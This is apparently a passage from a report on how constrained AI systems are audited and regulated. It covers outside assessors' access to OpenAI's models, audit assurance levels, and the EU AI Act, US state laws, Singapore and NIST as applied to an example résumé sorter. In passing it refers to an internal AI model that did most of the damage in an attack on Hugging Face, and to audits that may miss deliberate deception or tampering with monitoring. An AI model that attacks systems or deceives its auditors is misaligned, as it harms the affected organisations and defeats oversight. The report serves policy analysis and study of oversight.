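Companies had similar control in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several companies shared their most capable internal models, and METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

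Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models, which is a more serious restriction for anyone interested in containment because an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could report it to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which will receive the full findings, but not to the public or the next possible victim. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

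That falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Employees can point out what an assessor is missing. Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on the approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

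The rule about confirmation still lets Apollo Research publish something it learned from staff if it establishes the fact independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The terms call OpenAI's confirmation an "attestation", but it is a statement by the company, not evidence from hardware. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme and considers all four assessors good choices, though he thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

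Another gap is that the assessors' tasks mostly concern how models behave and whether tests and monitors would catch misbehaviour. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. But the July attack also depended on flaws in a shared software library. An outside check of the sandboxes and the services they share would test a different safeguard, and would probably need less access to secrets about how OpenAI trains its models.

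### How much assurance an audit gives

"Independently audited" can describe anything from three weeks of testing to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of auditing to distinguish such cases. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
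| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

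At the first level, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, they reproduce some of its tests and check whether staff followed the company's own rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all developers of advanced general-purpose AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that would carry out such audits, so they know the practical obstacles but could benefit from demand for the audits.

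Transluce's six weeks fit the first level of this scale in length, but its access to safety case documents fits the second. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to the second level overall. A favourable report from either could not rule out deliberate deception.

The levels suit companies that develop advanced models, and even the cheapest audit costs more than the $200,000 a year spent on monitoring in the sorter's example. The employer can still use the reasoning behind the levels. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors often examine the most visible product and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Even a thorough audit of the model's supplier would miss a recruiter's login in a backup file on the employer's server, which the technician would find in an afternoon. But the technician cannot check how the supplier trained the model or who can change it. The employer therefore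 needs the supplier's evidence about the model and its own evidence about everything it has connected to the model.

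## What AI law and official guidance allow constrained systems

An audit can show that the sorter's limits hold, but the law may require checks regardless. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One way a system can qualify as high-risk is through the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment.

### Four ways off the high-risk list

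Under the Act's text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. A system passes this test if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) give examples of systems that do and don't meet each condition.

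| Condition | What fits | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task. | Sorting school applications by the grade the child is applying for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of work a person has finished. | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| It detects patterns in past decisions. | Checking past benefits decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
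| It prepares for an assessment. | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending a decision on that claim |

According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the first condition exists because some tasks are so narrow that they pose little risk, and using AI for them in a sensitive field doesn't increase that risk.

A system that profiles people can't qualify under any of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

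The European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, because the conditions are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. (A provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.) The Commission also rules out any separate assessment of the system's risk, so a provider can't argue that its system meets none of the conditions but is safe anyway.

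This reading is not final, because the European Commission has published only a draft of its guidelines. The Act required the guidelines by February 2, 2026, but the draft came out on May 19. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that a consultation ran until July 23 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. National regulators will probably follow the final version, though it won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

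### The sorter's legal status

Sorting applications into two of the five folders might qualify as a narrow procedural task. The draft exempts a system that spots incomplete forms so that someone can return them to the applicant, which is close to sorting applications into the "incomplete" folder. Sorting into "other department" might qualify if the sorter only matches the job title on the application, but not if it judges where the applicant would do better.

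The other three labels, "interview", "second look" and "reject", are judgements about the applicant. The European Commission lists as high-risk a tool that labels candidates "high fit" or "low fit", even though recruiters can review and override its output. "Interview" and "reject" are the same kind of label. So the sorter is high-risk even in its original form, when it has only two tools, has no internet access and has not been asked to rank anyone.

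The sorter probably does profiling, which would settle the matter even without this comparison. It automatically processes résumés, which contain personal data and are read to evaluate how well someone would do a job. Grouping people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it needn't involve prediction or judgement. But a sorter that did only this would be no use to a recruiter, and rejecting people on those grounds would raise problems under discrimination law.

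The sorter's status is therefore the same with or without the ranking. The ranking only makes that status harder to dispute, because the draft lists ranking as a form of evaluation and as a sign that a task is more than procedural. An employer that waited until it added the ranking to check the law would have checked a year late.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk system, while the draft guidelines exempt a tool that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The two are consistent if "sorting" means judging candidates. An employer could get the exemption by turning its sorter into a tool that records each applicant's degree, past jobs and languages and leaves every choice to the recruiter, but the employer would then lose most of the time the sorter saves.

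### Purpose and access are different tests

None of the four conditions mentions tools, credentials or network access. The European Commission bases classification on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An engineer and a lawyer would therefore rank the sorter's later changes in almost opposite orders:

- **Calendar.** For the engineer, this was a possible route out of the network. Under the draft guidelines, a system that only schedules interviews is exempt, because scheduling is a narrow procedural task.
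- **Confirmation emails.** Permission to send any text to any address was the most dangerous new access. A system that only acknowledges applications is exempt too.
- **Ranking.** This added no tool, credential or connection. Legally, it is a standard example of a high-risk use.

Each approach misses some risks. A scheduling agent that logs in with a recruiter's own password could expose her whole mailbox and still be exempt from the Act's high-risk rules. A sorter in a perfect sandbox gets no exemption, which is reasonable because the sandbox doesn't prevent unfair rejections. The Act's high-risk list covers uses that can harm people even when a system does exactly what its owner wants.

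Technical limits can still matter in three indirect ways.

Built-in limits can support a supplier's claim about what its system is for. If a supplier markets a general assistant for almost any task, the European Commission will treat recruitment as one of its purposes, especially if that use is feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the supplier's examples or marketing promote it. A supplier whose product can't open job applications at all has a better case that recruitment isn't one of its purposes than a supplier that only prohibits this use, although its documents still need to be consistent.

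Limits can also reduce how much human oversight a high-risk system needs. Article 14 of the Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For the sorter, this could justify checking a sample of rejections instead of approving every filing, but it would be hard to justify checking no rejections at all.

The third way concerns products such as lifts and medical devices, where AI can be high-risk because it is a safety component. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI that a product uses only for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes unrelated to safety. The exclusion doesn't apply if a failure of the AI would endanger health or safety. If an AI system saves energy by deciding where an empty lift waits, and separate hardware keeps the lift safe whatever the AI does, the maker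 can argue that an AI failure would endanger nobody. This is the nearest the Act comes to aviation's partitioning, though a regulator or court might read the provision differently.

### Human approval, split systems and agents

According to the European Commission, putting a human in the loop does not by itself lower an AI system's risk category, though many companies would expect it to. A system that sorts job applications stays on the high-risk list even if a recruiter approves every decision, because its purpose is still to select applicants. Human involvement can help show that the AI's own task is narrow or preparatory. For high-risk systems, human oversight is already one of the required duties.

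Splitting the résumé sorter into parts doesn't exempt it either, because the European Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system. Suppose one model extracts skills from each résumé, another compares them with the job description, and a third moves the file. The first and third might each look like a narrow procedural task, but any exemptions they would have separately no longer count.

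The same rule covers agents that act together for a high-risk purpose. Under the draft, the sorter and the agent that sent its invitations and rejections overnight would be one high-risk system, regardless of which department owned them. Treating them as one system addresses the connection between them better than two separate safety cases would.

The draft is less clear about agents in general. One paragraph denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would exclude an interview scheduler because it exchanges messages with other agents. An earlier paragraph limits the rule to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, which is the more sensible reading. The final guidelines could clarify which reading applies, since more and more office software will consist of connected agents.

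Parts that are truly separate can keep their exemption. For example, a program that receives only each applicant's name and email address and sends everyone the same acknowledgement does not influence who gets the job.

### What an exempt system still owes

The provider decides for itself whether a system is exempt. Before release, the provider must write down the system's purpose, why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why it doesn't profile anyone. The provider must also enter the system in a public EU database and give authorities the written assessment if they ask.

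In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept this registration but shortened it. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what remains: contact details, the system's name and purpose, the condition the provider relies on, and whether the system is still on the market. The amendment removed two items, including a short summary of the provider's reasons. A rejected applicant can therefore learn that a company claims its tool performs "a narrow procedural task", but not why, because only the authorities can get the full explanation.

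According to the European Commission, national authorities may reassess a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, order the provider to meet the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them. How well this works will depend on how many of the providers' assessments the authorities read.

### What the sorter's employer would owe, and when

The employer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system by building a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model. It would have to manage risks, keep logs and technical documents, ensure human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. It would not usually need an outside audit, because the Act lets providers of recruitment systems check their own compliance.

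The Act would also help the employer get the evidence that only the model's supplier has. Under the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amended text, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If the employer had instead adapted a finished AI product, the product's original provider would have to share its documentation and known failure modes, and allow access for testing. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a disclaimer can remove the duty even when a similar one wouldn't keep the original provider's own product off the high-risk list.

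None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to December 2, 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

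A system already in use before the high-risk rules take effect has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the employer starts using the sorter in 2026 and doesn't change it, the rules may never apply to it. Adding the ranking in 2028 would probably count as a significant change, and replacing the model might. This exemption depends on when the system came into use rather than on its limits, and it gives the employer a reason to avoid improvements, including some that would make the sorter fairer.

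### Narrow models under the EU's general-purpose rules

The AI Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and under these rules a limit on a model's capability does reduce the developer's obligations. As a rough test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

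A model that meets both criteria still falls outside the rules if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines give the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10²⁴ operations. It produces text and used ten times the threshold, but it can't do much else. The exception depends on what the model can do, so a general-purpose model is still covered when a customer uses it for one task.

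Of the four narrow models suppliers offered the employer earlier, only the purpose-built one would clearly fall outside these rules, because the other three are still general. The employer wouldn't take on the developer's duties by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, because under the guidelines a company that does so generally takes on those duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

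Using a purpose-built model would relieve its developer of these duties, but the finished sorter would still be high-risk because it would select job applicants.

A second kind of relief applies to the largest models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties on testing, security and incident reporting. Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. This is an inability argument, or close to one, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. The developer would presumably need evidence about what the model itself can do, even without a sandbox, because anyone who obtained the model could remove the sandbox.

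### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws for developers of the most advanced models, and all three select developers mainly by size.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

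SB 53 leaves a little room for constraints, but only in its definitions. A frontier model has to be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only to predict the weather would fall outside the law, however much computing its training used.

Limits on access don't have this effect. A developer's framework can list sandboxes as a way of reducing risk, but the developer still has to publish the framework and report incidents. SB 53 also requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. That is sensible, given that an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

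New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to large developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could check whether a developer's systems really have the constraints it claims, but good constraints don't exempt a developer from the audits.

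Thresholds of this kind are easy to check, since a regulator needs only training records and financial accounts, but they are a crude measure of danger. A small company can give a rented model full control of its customers' bank accounts without having any duties under these three laws. A large developer has the same basic duties for a frontier model even if it never connects the model to anything.

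### Singapore and NIST

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, comes closest to the idea of architectural constraints. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting its tools, permissions and autonomy. It also recommends human accountability, testing, monitoring and user training.

The framework is voluntary and does not formally offer lighter checks in exchange for limits. It does so indirectly by recommending human approval at important points, such as before irreversible or high-stakes actions. An agent that can't take such actions reaches fewer of those points, so its operator needs fewer approvals. The agent still needs testing and monitoring, and the organisation remains legally responsible for what the agent does.

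The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to constrain and monitor what they can access. In February it launched an initiative on standards for agents, and another NIST centre published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive authority. NIST treats limits on access in this work as a security measure to use along with monitoring. The work doesn't reduce any legal duty, though future NIST standards could give companies and auditors a common way to describe and test constraints.

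### The regimes compared

| Regime | What earns relief | Who decides | Proof | What ends the relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | A task that meets one of four conditions, without profiling | The provider, though authorities can overrule it | A written assessment and an entry in the database | A new purpose, profiling, or a role in a larger high-risk system |
| EU, general-purpose models | A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | Evidence of what the model can do | Further training that makes the model general |
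| EU, systemic risk | Characteristics that rule out systemic risk | The Commission | Detailed arguments from the developer | New evidence of systemic risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | Mainly small size; in California, also a model that isn't general | The developer, subject to state enforcement | Mainly records of computing and revenue | Growth past a threshold |
| Singapore | No formal relief, but fewer actions that need approval | The organisation | Its own risk assessment | Wider access or more autonomy |
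| NIST | None | Nobody | None | Not applicable |

The employer's legal duties therefore depend more on where it uses the sorter than on the sorter's sandbox. If it started using the sorter in Lyon in 2028, the EU's high-risk duties would apply from the first day. In Chicago, it would have no duties under SB 315, because it doesn't develop frontier models. It could still face a discrimination claim like the one against Workday, and the sorter's lack of an email tool would not be a defence.
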